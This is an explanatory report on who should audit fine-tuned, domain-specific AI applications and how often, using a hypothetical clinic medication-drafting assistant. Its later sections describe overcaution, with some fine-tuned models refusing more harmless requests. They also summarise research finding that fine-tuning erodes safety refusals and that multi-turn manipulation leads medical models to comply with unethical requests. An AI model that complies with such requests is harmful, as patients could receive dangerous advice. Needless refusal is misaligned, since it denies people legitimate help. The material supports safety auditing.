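# Who should audit fine-tuned, domain-specific AI applications, and how often

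## What is being audited, and what counts as an audit?

A domain-specific AI application is a software product that uses an AI model in one field, such as medicine, hiring or law. An audit of one is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding other people can rely on. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) dates the field of AI auditing to 2014. At that time, one organisation typically designed and ran an advanced system for a single purpose. Now one company tends to train a general model, and many others adapt it for their own uses. The people an application affects therefore deal with a product made by several organisations, none of which can see the whole of it.

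### From a general model to a product

In pre-training, the first step, a *model developer* trains a large language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, until the model can produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. The resulting *pre-trained model*, or base model, consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download and change these *open-weight* models.

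An *application developer* then trains the base model further on a much smaller set of specialised examples. This is called *fine-tuning*, and a small team can afford it. *Lightweight Large Language Model for Medication Enquiry* (Elangovan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes Med-Pal, a chatbot for medication questions. Pharmacists in Singapore wrote 1,100 question-and-answer pairs covering 110 common medicines, and the team fine-tuned five open models on them using a single graphics card. Their technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A pharmacist graded the models' answers and gave top marks for both accuracy and safety to 71.9% of the best model's answers and 18.2% of the weakest model's. All five models had learned from the same examples, so the choice of base model still mattered a great deal after fine-tuning.

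A fine-tuned model is only one component of what people use. Med-Pal's builders added a system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every question, and filters that scan both question and answer for forbidden content, such as advice to buy drugs online without a prescription. The *application* consists of the model, its prompts, documents, filters and interface, and the working routine around it. The routine is included because it determines what reaches a person. For example, a nurse may catch a mistake in an AI-drafted reply before it does harm. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

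The organisation that uses the application in its own work is the *deployer*.

### Five clinics and a drafting assistant

In a hypothetical case, a group of five clinics receives more medication questions through its patient portal than its staff can answer promptly, so it subscribes to an assistant from a small software firm. The firm downloaded an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on several thousand medication questions with pharmacists' answers, and connected it to a library of drug leaflets. The firm runs the assistant on a server it manages for the clinics. The assistant drafts a reply to each patient using their message and a summary of their record, and a nurse edits the draft and sends it.

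In a similar real case, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues fine-tuned open models of about this size on 144,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large US academic hospital (*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, 2026). They chose small models partly because hospitals often prefer to run a model locally when messages contain private health information.

Control over the assistant divides as follows.

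| Part of the application | Who controls it | What the clinics can see |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: weights and training data | Model developer | The weights, which are public; rarely the data |
| Fine-tuned weights and fine-tuning data | Software firm | Whatever the firm agrees to share |
| Prompts, filters and leaflet library | Software firm | Whatever the firm agrees to share |
| Patient records and messages | Clinics | Everything |
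| Working routine: who checks drafts, and for how long | Clinics | Everything |

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the reply fails to warn her about bleeding. The base model may have been weak on drug interactions. The firm's training examples may not have covered this risk, or a filter may have removed the warning. Her record may not have listed the warfarin, or the nurse may have missed the omission while rushing to clear forty messages before lunch. If she bleeds, the clinics will hear about it first, but without help they can investigate only her record and the nurse's review.

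### What makes an examination an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process. The auditor gathers objective evidence, compares it with criteria, and reports the result as a finding. At the clinics, one criterion might be that every reply to a patient on warfarin who asks about pain relief must warn against ibuprofen. The auditor pulls 300 such drafts from the past three months, checks them against the records, and reports that 18 lacked the warning. A criterion like this, drawn from a rule or standard of the field such as a clinical guideline or a statute, is a *domain requirement*.

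*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) calls for criteria that an auditor can observe and judge unambiguously. Analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the criteria beforehand. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, show this with the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US criminal justice system. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders at a higher rate. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in each group.

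Several other activities resemble audits and are often called audits. A *benchmark evaluation* measures performance on a set of test questions. The software firm runs one when it asks the assistant 500 medication questions and counts the good answers. *Audit Cards* (2025) treats an evaluation as a test run during an audit, and the audit as the formal process around it. Seegmiller and colleagues set a harder test by comparing drafts with expert clinicians' replies to the same messages. On average across three fine-tuned models, a clinician could have kept about 15% of a draft and would have had to write about 84% of the reply from scratch. Good replies can differ in wording and detail, so a low match does not prove a draft unsafe, and the score does not show which patients get the worst drafts. Results also depend on the test population. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a sepsis prediction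 model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record software. In external testing, the model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below the advertised figure.

An *impact assessment* is an open-ended inquiry into what a system might do to people, usually carried out by people who work for the organisation whose system it is. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with an audit, which more narrowly compares a system's actual behaviour with stated expectations. The clinics' medical director would be writing an impact assessment if, before signing the contract, she listed the patients who might fare worse with drafted replies, such as those who write in Spanish or take ten medicines.

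*Routine monitoring* means tracking a few figures continuously without reaching a verdict. A practice manager who charts the weekly share of drafts that nurses discard is monitoring, and an auditor may later use her chart as evidence. *Certification* means that a recognised body attests, based on an audit, that something met a standard. The certificate may not cover the application itself. If the firm holds a certificate for its quality-management system, an auditor has looked at how the firm organises its work but may never have read a reply about warfarin.

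The term "audit" has no settled meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for examining the technology and uses "assurance" for examining technology and process together. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "assessment" as the general term and treat an audit as one systematic, evidence-based form of it.

Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes governance audits, which examine the organisation that develops the model, from model audits, which test the base model before release, and application audits, which examine a product built on it. An application audit has two parts. A *functionality audit* checks whether the application's purpose is lawful and fits the base model's intended use; at the clinics, an auditor might begin by checking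 whether the model's licence allows medical use. An *impact audit* examines how the outputs affect different users, groups and the environment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* recommends auditing one use case at a time, because the difficulty with language models is how many uses people find for them. The same base model could draft both warfarin advice and rejection letters to job applicants.

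### Who conducts the audit, and when

In a *first-party audit*, an organisation examines itself. The firm does this when its staff test the assistant, and the clinics do it when a senior nurse reviews how colleagues handle drafts. In a *second-party audit*, a customer examines a supplier, as when the clinics send someone to inspect the firm. In a *third-party audit*, a body independent of both, such as a regulator or a certification body, carries out the examination.

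Hired consultants are hard to classify under this scheme. If the firm pays a consultancy to audit the assistant, the ISO definitions make this a first-party audit because it is done on the firm's own behalf. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the developer's contractors second-party auditors and reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues note that some people would call the same consultancy a third party. A clinic manager who sees "third-party audited" on the firm's website therefore has good reason to ask who paid. Independence is also difficult in small organisations, where, according to the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines, internal auditors may not be fully independent of the work they examine. For example, the clinics may employ only one pharmacist, who chose the assistant and would also have to audit it.

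Timing changes what an auditor can learn. Before deployment, the firm can fix a fault before it harms anyone, but it has only test questions to work with. After deployment, the auditor can examine real messages, edits and sometimes injuries. Vadlamani and colleagues note that testing before deployment often misses shifts in the mix of cases, users adapting to the system's outputs, and uses that nobody planned. They add that repairs are harder after deployment because the developer has to make them quickly and on a running system.

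A *snapshot audit* takes place once or at intervals. In a *continuous audit*, software constantly checks the system against the criteria while it is in use. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar want application audits to be continuous, which would be demanding for five clinics. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates continuous audit as the most technically demanding and least mature option, even for the largest AI companies. It requires monitoring infrastructure, engineers to maintain it, digital skills that audit teams often lack, and someone to check the auditing software itself.

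### What the auditor can see

An auditor with only *querying access*, which the literature calls black-box access, can send inputs and read outputs. For example, the auditor could send the assistant a thousand invented questions, in pairs that differ only in the patient's age or fluency in English, and compare the drafts. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes this kind of testing as well suited to gathering evidence of unlawful discrimination. But *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a black-box auditor cannot study a system's filters separately from the rest of the system. If a draft lacks the warfarin warning, the auditor can establish that it is missing but not which part of the system dropped it.

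*Access to data* adds the logs of real use, the current prompts, the document library and, at the clinics, the patient records and the nurses' edits. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) calls having logs, prompts and documents grey-box access, and describes it as typical for companies that use someone else's model. But Casper and colleagues use the same term for a partial view of a model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its choice of words.

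With *access to weights and documents*, an auditor can go further still. Access to the weights (white-box access) allows stronger attacks on the model, study of its internal workings, and trial fine-tuning to bring out dormant behaviour. Access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, helps the auditor trace a fault to its origin. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data.

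That work also argues that auditors should at least be able to query the system under audit, because this gives them concrete evidence about it. This is consistent with the view of Casper and colleagues that querying alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. The clinics' situation is unusual but compatible with both positions. Anyone can download the weights of their base model, but an auditor who wants to know what happened to patients would probably learn more from the clinics' own records, which are closed to outsiders for good privacy reasons.

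### Why it is hard to say who should audit, and how often

The party closest to the effects often has the least money and the least access. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey that asked hospitals about three local checks on their predictive models: accuracy testing, bias testing, and monitoring after introduction. Of the hospitals that used such models, 46.7% carried out all three checks on most or all of them, and 32.6% did not carry out any of the three on most of their models. Other survey figures in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* show that well-resourced health systems evaluate their models more often than rural hospitals do. A group of five clinics with a drafting assistant is unlikely to do better than these hospitals, because it probably has fewer resources and because free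 text is harder to score than predictions.

The clinics also cannot make up for gaps further up the chain. Writing about the most advanced closed models, Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. The clinics cannot order that audit. Which of the three organisations is responsible for a gap is a legal question, and in 2023 Mökander and colleagues described the division of responsibility between model developers and those who build on their work as unresolved.

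The other difficulty is that the application being audited keeps changing. The firm may rewrite a prompt or fine-tune again on newer examples. If the application relies on a model hosted by another company, that company can change it too, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) concludes that a deployer in this position cannot certify its system just once. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The field's rules also change. If a drug regulator issues a new warning about warfarin, a draft that met every criterion before the warning can fail afterward, even if the software hasn't changed.

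## What does an impact audit of an application examine?

An impact audit examines how an application's outputs affect people and their surroundings, regardless of what its builders intended. At the five clinics, the auditor would read the replies patients received about their medicines and determine which patients ended up worse off, by how much, and whether the assistant was the cause. In Mökander and colleagues' 2023 scheme, an impact audit is one part of an application audit, which draws on two upstream audits.

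### Three layers of audit

In a governance audit, the auditor reviews the model developer's quality and risk management, records how the model was developed, and identifies who in the company is responsible for what. In a model audit, Mökander and colleagues would test at least the base model's performance on many tasks, its robustness to unexpected input, its truthfulness, and how easily someone could extract personal data from it. These tests only partly apply to specialised products. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions from 38 subject areas, measures overall truthfulness, but a model that scores well may still give false answers in a specialised field. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour after the model audit.

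Each audit produces material for the others. The model developer has to state the model's purpose and forbidden uses during the governance audit, and document the model's weaknesses during the model audit. The application auditor uses both to check whether the builders of a product respected the model's limits. The application audit produces logs of how the product behaved in practice, which the model developer should use to revise the model and its documentation. The next governance auditor checks that the developer has a procedure for making these revisions.

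Suppose a model audit shows that the clinics' base model is weak on drug interactions. The application auditor would check whether the software firm compensated for this weakness, perhaps through its leaflet library, and would report any remaining failures to the model developer. This reporting is unreliable with an open-weight model, because the developer may never have heard of the firm.

Auditors give the firm's management little scrutiny under this scheme. Mökander and colleagues also considered governance audits of application developers, but expected them to be difficult because many scattered firms build on each model. Their application auditor checks that the firm tested its product, plans to monitor it and has a procedure for failures. The auditor could easily miss how the firm chose its fine-tuning examples.

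### Functionality: is the purpose lawful, and does it fit the model?

A functionality audit has two checks. In the legality check, the auditor compares the application's purpose with the statutes, sector guidelines, professional codes and ethical principles that apply. For the clinics, the auditor asks whether the firm may process patient records and whether a nurse may send medication advice that software drafted. If the answer is no, the audit can stop, because the quality of the drafts no longer matters.

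In the fit check, the auditor reads the base model's documentation as well as its licence. The documentation might list the languages the model developer tested, and Spanish might not be among them. This check also catches exaggerated marketing. If the firm advertises "safe answers in thirty languages" and the developer tested eight, the firm should have its own evidence for the other twenty-two.

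Mökander and colleagues explain in their 2024 version of the scheme that the reliability of the fit check is limited by the quality of the documents it uses. If nobody has audited the clinics' base model or its developer, the auditor has to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

### Impact: what do the outputs do?

In an impact audit, the auditor sets aside the application's purpose and design and treats it as a system that turns inputs into outputs. Some harms are allocational, meaning that people unfairly lose money, work or care. These dominate in hiring, where auditors typically compare how often an application selects members of different groups. Other harms are representational, such as when a system portrays one group less favourably than another. Environmental effects come mainly from the computing power a model uses, which is modest for one small model on one server.

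Mökander and colleagues want impact audits done both before and after deployment. Before deployment, the auditor can run the application in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of its working environment. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* is a tutorial on building one for patient messages, where early tests inside the live record system could corrupt data or endanger patients. But a sandbox contains only the situations someone thought to include, so the auditor also tries to anticipate effects by analysis, for example by asking how nurses will use the assistant when two of them are off sick.

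After deployment, the auditor can supplement snapshot or continuous checks of the outputs with interviews to find effects on users that those checks miss. For example, a patient may have received a correct reply but found it so cold that she stopped asking questions.

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that impacts are hard to audit, because an application and its surroundings change each other and some effects arrive through long chains of causes. They cite the years researchers have spent trying to establish whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms cause polarisation, and suggest that legislators may have to define which indirect effects count. The clinics face the same problem on a smaller scale. If more of their patients go to hospital with bleeding after the assistant arrives, the reason might be the assistant, a new doctor's prescribing habits or an ageing patient list, and there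 would be too few cases to tell which. An auditor would do better to count serious errors in replies, which are easier to trace to the assistant, although such errors don't always lead to injury.

Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers of large language models, but would use application audits more selectively. They want audit results made public, at least in summary, and insist that auditors be independent. They also note that application auditors typically need expertise in the field. They give no rule for choosing which applications to audit, and who should audit them is outside the paper's scope. For a small deployer, the answers to those two questions determine whether an audit happens at all.

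### Harm that arises between components

More recently, Neumann and Singh have objected to the layers themselves. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), they argue that audits of models and audits of finished applications both neglect what happens in between. They call it a *cascade* when one component's output changes what the next component does, so that small effects can add up.

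Their example is a mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A third-party classifier classifies the messages together as a crisis and passes a crisis plan to the language model, which writes a reply to match. The employee's passing remark is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file, even though each component may have worked as designed.

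A cascade can also run across organisations, none of which sees all of it. Neumann and Singh's *Caught in the Cascade* (2025) describes a physician who does not know that her question passes through privacy filters, a terminology standardiser and a knowledge base before it reaches the model. Any of these may change her question.

Both papers are conceptual and do not measure how often such harm occurs, but an experiment supports the underlying point. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) took 2,400 real hospital cases of abdominal pain and divided diagnosis into three tasks: ordering tests, reading laboratory values and naming the disease. They used half of the cases to find the best model for each task, then combined those three models into one system. The best model for naming the disease had been right in 78% of cases when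 working alone. On the other half of the cases, the combined system named the right disease in 67.7%, while a different combination did so in 77.4%. The system built from the best models beat only two of the 25 other combinations. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the experiment shows that good component results did not guarantee a good system.

Something similar could happen at the clinics. Suppose their record system exports a summary of each patient's ten most recently started medicines. The summary passes its test because every medicine on it is correct. The firm's search tool finds the right leaflet passages for the medicines it receives, and the model drafts replies that are faithful to those passages. A patient who takes twelve medicines then asks about ibuprofen. One of the twelve is warfarin, a blood thinner, but she started it years ago, so it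 is no longer on the summary. The search tool therefore returns the passage on ibuprofen doses but does not return the one on blood thinners. The draft reply is fluent and cites a genuine leaflet, but following it could put her in hospital.

An impact audit of the final replies could catch this if the sample included enough patients like her. Neumann and Singh accept that application audits detect some of these effects. Their stronger complaint is that such audits often cannot establish the cause and may miss combinations that arise only under particular conditions.

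A *system-level audit* would also trace individual messages through the application, recording what each component received and passed on. The auditor would then change one component at a time and rerun the same messages to see whether the error disappears. The tests should also cover different settings and check that safety filters still work when something upstream changes. Neumann and Singh present most of this as a research agenda, and warn that some components interact so closely that nobody can isolate one as the cause. A system-level audit also requires more access. Mökander and colleagues consider it typically sufficient for an application audit to be able to query the application, sometimes with its input data, but finding the missing warfarin would require the clinics' exported summaries and the firm's search logs.

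### From affected groups to test cases

An auditor of the clinics' assistant would begin by listing the people it affects. Older patients belong near the top. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that people over 55 wrote 65% of the portal messages in one research project. The list should also include people who never see a draft, such as the nurses, and patients who telephone because they do not use the portal. Those patients may wait longer if staff turn their attention to the inbox.

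The audit next examines the harms an application could cause. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) offers auditors a list of 59 types of error in AI-drafted replies, developed from messages at Stanford's hospital and clinics. A physician who applied the list to 100 drafts found at least one error in 57. Errors of clinical reasoning appeared in 54 drafts, communication errors in 16, bias or stigma in two, and privacy problems in none. The researchers deliberately chose half of the drafts from those an automated checker had flagged, so 57% is not the error rate of ordinary drafts. The review could also have missed some bias, because a reviewer who looks at one draft at a time can spot an insulting phrase but can't tell whether one group receives more wrong answers than another.

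An application's output can cause harm by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. A draft medical message, for example, can be unsafe because it fails to ask "are you taking anything else?" *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* examines drafts for primary care messages from a model that could see patients' medication lists but not their clinic notes. Among 139 general messages, reviewers found shortcomings in how the draft gathered information in 37% and in how it delivered information in 40%.

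The auditor then needs measures that reflect effects on patients. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, studies in this field often report edit distance (how much the clinician changed) and message length. Both are easy to compute, but they mainly describe the work of staff. For patients, the central measure would be the share of replies with a serious error. The auditor must define "serious" before looking at any data, for example as an error that could lead to hospital treatment or death if the patient followed the reply. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) cite a test of GPT-4, a model from 2023, on 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of its drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

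The start of the clinics' audit plan might look like this.

| Who is affected | Possible harm | Measure | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who take more than ten medicines | The reply overlooks an interaction | Share of replies with a serious error | Warfarin is the oldest of twelve prescriptions, and the patient asks about ibuprofen |
| Patients who write in Spanish | The assistant misreads the question | The same share, compared with English | One question in both languages, with the same record |
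| Patients with urgent symptoms | The reply treats an emergency as routine | Share of urgent messages that get advice to seek care at once | A request for a refill that mentions black stools |
| Patients over 75 | The instructions are too long to follow | Share who can repeat the instruction correctly | When to stop a medicine before surgery |
| Nurses | Checking drafts takes longer than writing | Minutes per reply, with and without drafts | A timed session with 40 messages |

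One live trial that Hu and colleagues review shows why the last row is needed. Physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages.

### How many cases are enough?

If a pharmacist grades 300 randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of drawing 300 clean drafts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives 0.99%, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean drafts gives approximately the same bound. If the clinics send 2,000 such replies a month, a 1% rate would still mean 20 serious errors. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the pharmacist would have to grade about 3,000 drafts and find no serious errors.

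This assumes a grader who recognises every serious error. Software could grade far more drafts, but the better of the two automated checkers that Chen and colleagues tested found only about 58% of the specific errors the physician had marked. If a checker catches serious errors at that rate, the upper bound after 300 drafts with none flagged is about 1.7% instead of 1%.

Comparing two groups takes more cases. Suppose that 4% of drafts for most patients contain a serious error, against 8% for patients who take more than ten medicines. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the *power* of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists (its *significance level*). These choices correspond to the standard values 0.84 and 1.96, and the number of drafts needed in each group is approximately

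(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.08 − 0.04)² ≈ 550.

That makes 1,100 drafts in all, which would take the pharmacist 55 hours at three minutes each. An auditor who graded only 300 drafts, 150 from each group, would miss this doubling of the error rate about seven times in ten. A finding of "no significant difference between groups" is therefore weak assurance unless the auditor also states how large a difference the test could have detected.

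An auditor can review far fewer messages by sampling each group of patients separately. If one message in ten comes from a patient on more than ten medicines, a simple random sample would have to contain 5,500 messages to include 550 from those patients.

To compare languages, the auditor can use matched pairs, sending the same question in English and in Spanish with the same record attached, so that differences between patients don't affect the result. If 3% of pairs go wrong in both languages, 5% only in Spanish and 1% only in English, the error rates are again 8% and 4%, but about 290 pairs are enough. However, the messages have to be invented or translated, so they may lack the misspellings and half-finished thoughts of real ones.

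Every extra comparison also adds a chance of a false alarm. If the assistant treats everyone alike, ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor should name the two or three most important comparisons in advance and treat the others as leads to follow up.

### From field records to a finding

Test cases show what the assistant can get wrong, but to learn what reached patients, the auditor needs records of real use that link each message to its draft, the nurse's edits and the reply she sent. Hospital record systems can already supply much of this. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs to follow 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software produced a draft for every message,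 although 80% of the messages received no response. An audit that counted errors in all drafts would badly misjudge how many patients those errors reached.

The auditor should also test the nurse's review, because the clinics rely on it as a safeguard. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it came without one. The participants themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer, so part of the gap may exist because those wrong answers were already more convincing. Even so, the result suggests that nurses may miss more errors when the assistant's drafts cite the leaflets they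 are based on.

Editing can also introduce mistakes. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the model what to change, instead of rewriting the draft themselves, saved the doctors effort but introduced errors. The auditor should grade both the draft and the reply that was sent. In the sandbox, the auditor can also mix drafts with known errors among ordinary ones and count how many the nurses catch.

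Suppose the auditor now grades the draft and the final reply for 550 messages from each group. Among patients on more than ten medicines, 45 drafts contain a serious error, and the nurses correct 18 of them. Among the other patients, 24 drafts contain one, and the nurses correct 15. So 27 dangerous replies (4.9%) reached patients on more than ten medicines and 9 (1.6%) reached the others, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.4). The nurses' review widened the relative gap between the groups. The error rate for patients on many medicines was about twice that of the others in the drafts and three times as high in the replies.

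Patients with long medication lists might also have received worse answers before the assistant was introduced. The auditor therefore grades 550 replies that nurses wrote to such patients unaided in the previous year and finds 11 serious errors, or 2.0%. The increase to 4.9% is larger than chance would readily explain, but it does not prove that the assistant caused the additional errors, because staffing or the mix of questions may also have changed. The auditor then examines the trace. When the 27 failed messages are rerun with complete medication lists, 19 of the new drafts no longer contain the error.

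The auditor can now report that patients who take more than ten medicines receive dangerous replies about three times as often as other patients, and that the main cause is a ten-item limit in the summary exported by the clinics' record system. The clinics should have the limit lifted, and until then nurses should answer these patients without a draft. The other eight failures need a separate explanation. Someone should telephone the 27 patients before the auditor finishes the report.

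## Does an audit of the base model still hold after fine-tuning?

An audit of the base model holds only in part after fine-tuning. Suppose the clinics' software firm has a recent audit showing that its base model refused nearly all harmful requests, and has since fine-tuned that model on pharmacists' answers. The fine-tuned model may refuse fewer of them. Experiments since 2023 have often found such a loss, although its size varies widely and some models are safer after fine-tuning.

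### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Before releasing a model, its developer usually uses safety training to teach it to decline certain requests. For example, if a patient asks the clinics how many of her tablets would be fatal, the assistant should not draft a reply that gives a number. Fine-tuning then makes the firm's example answers more likely. It does not reward the model for continuing to refuse, and pharmacists' answers to ordinary questions contain few refusals.

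For *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, although the training data were harmless.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the loss of safety comes from the content of the examples or from the training process. The team kept the questions from both collections but had a small Llama model write the answers, then fine-tuned the model on its own answers. It became much less harmful than a model trained on human-written answers, so the unfamiliar content or format of the answers seems to cause most of the loss. The team also cites earlier work in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats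 reduced safety the most. Dosing instructions often use these formats.

Fine-tuning seems to weaken a model's internal basis for refusal without erasing it. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, compared a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the averages gives a "refusal direction", and pushing the model's activity along it makes a refusal more likely. At the layer they examined, the signal along this direction was about a quarter weaker in a medical version of Llama 2 than in the original.

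Longer fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety further. According to a theoretical analysis, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the first training steps may avoid the parts of a model that matter for safety, but the shape of the training objective gradually steers later steps into them. Under the conditions it assumes, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long would multiply the loss by 16. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, further passes through the data either increased harmfulness or left it at its raised level, which fits the general idea but does not test the formula.

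### How much safety do models lose?

In their main experiment, Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Dolly dataset and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They also saved a copy after each pass through the data, which produced many of their 150 fine-tuned versions. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. After fine-tuning, the share of requests fulfilled rose substantially for every combination.

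The scores also varied between runs that should have been equivalent. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one random seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeating the test on the same model also gave different scores, because language models choose their words partly at random. One model refused to write abuse about Asian students on one attempt but wrote it on another.

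A training recipe does not determine exactly how the resulting model behaves. If the clinics' firm repeats its training on the same data with a new seed, the new weights may be several points safer or less safe, so an audit result applies only to the weights the auditor tested.

The same team found the opposite effect when it fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's online service. These models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original. According to the service's log, OpenAI had checked each model against its usage policies before enabling it, and the team inferred that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service. A firm that trains an open-weight model on its own server does not get this check. The models fine-tuned through OpenAI still sometimes produced threats and insults that the original had not.

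Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals only modestly. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance. Two of them had reliably refused harmful requests beforehand. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of 200 such requests that these two failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. The third model, TinyLlama, had refused none of the requests before fine-tuning, so the test could not show any loss.

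An earlier version of that study reported that one model's failure rate rose from 13% to 70% after legal training. The program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often used curly ones, so the program missed refusals. With the counting corrected, the rates were 8.5% and 10.2%. An auditor who relies on automatic scoring should read some of the answers before reporting a large increase in failures.

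Publicly shared models vary even more. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested eight public relatives of the safety-trained Llama-3.2-1B model. On average, the relatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original, with results ranging from 17.5 points lower to 6.2 points higher. The largest drop came from the version Meta released without this safety training. Excluding that version reduces the average loss to 3.1 points, though the remaining seven include a model whose makers deliberately removed its refusals. Four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety but refused more harmless requests. For the clinics, that would mean more drafts telling patients to ask someone else.

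### What happens to medical models?

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Each conversation starts with an innocent question and builds to a clearly unethical request over three turns. Two other language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

The clearest evidence of the effect of medical fine-tuning comes from two pairs of models, each made up of a Qwen3 model and the II-Medical model fine-tuned from it. Qwen3-8B scored 5.60, and its medical version scored 4.50. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was safer to begin with, at 6.40, but its score fell further after fine-tuning, to 4.85. To check the scoring, three people rated 327 answers, and their ratings largely agreed with the automatic ones (a rank correlation of 0.80).

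Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third. Auditors who ask each harmful question only once would miss most of this weakness. However, the tests were deliberate attempts to manipulate a model, which few of the clinics' patients are likely to make, and both fine-tuned models came from one developer.

Results for other medical models are mixed. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave the models 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient the medicine labelled for another, and measured how often the responses violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. When they compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, the medical model was safer in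 seven pairs. The medical models' average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.45).

Although the average change was near zero, individual models changed in both directions. The UltraMedical models had lower violation rates than their general counterparts, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models had higher ones. MedGemma became less safe at 4 billion parameters and safer at 27 billion. An auditor who knows only that a model was fine-tuned on medical data therefore can't predict whether it became safer or less safe.

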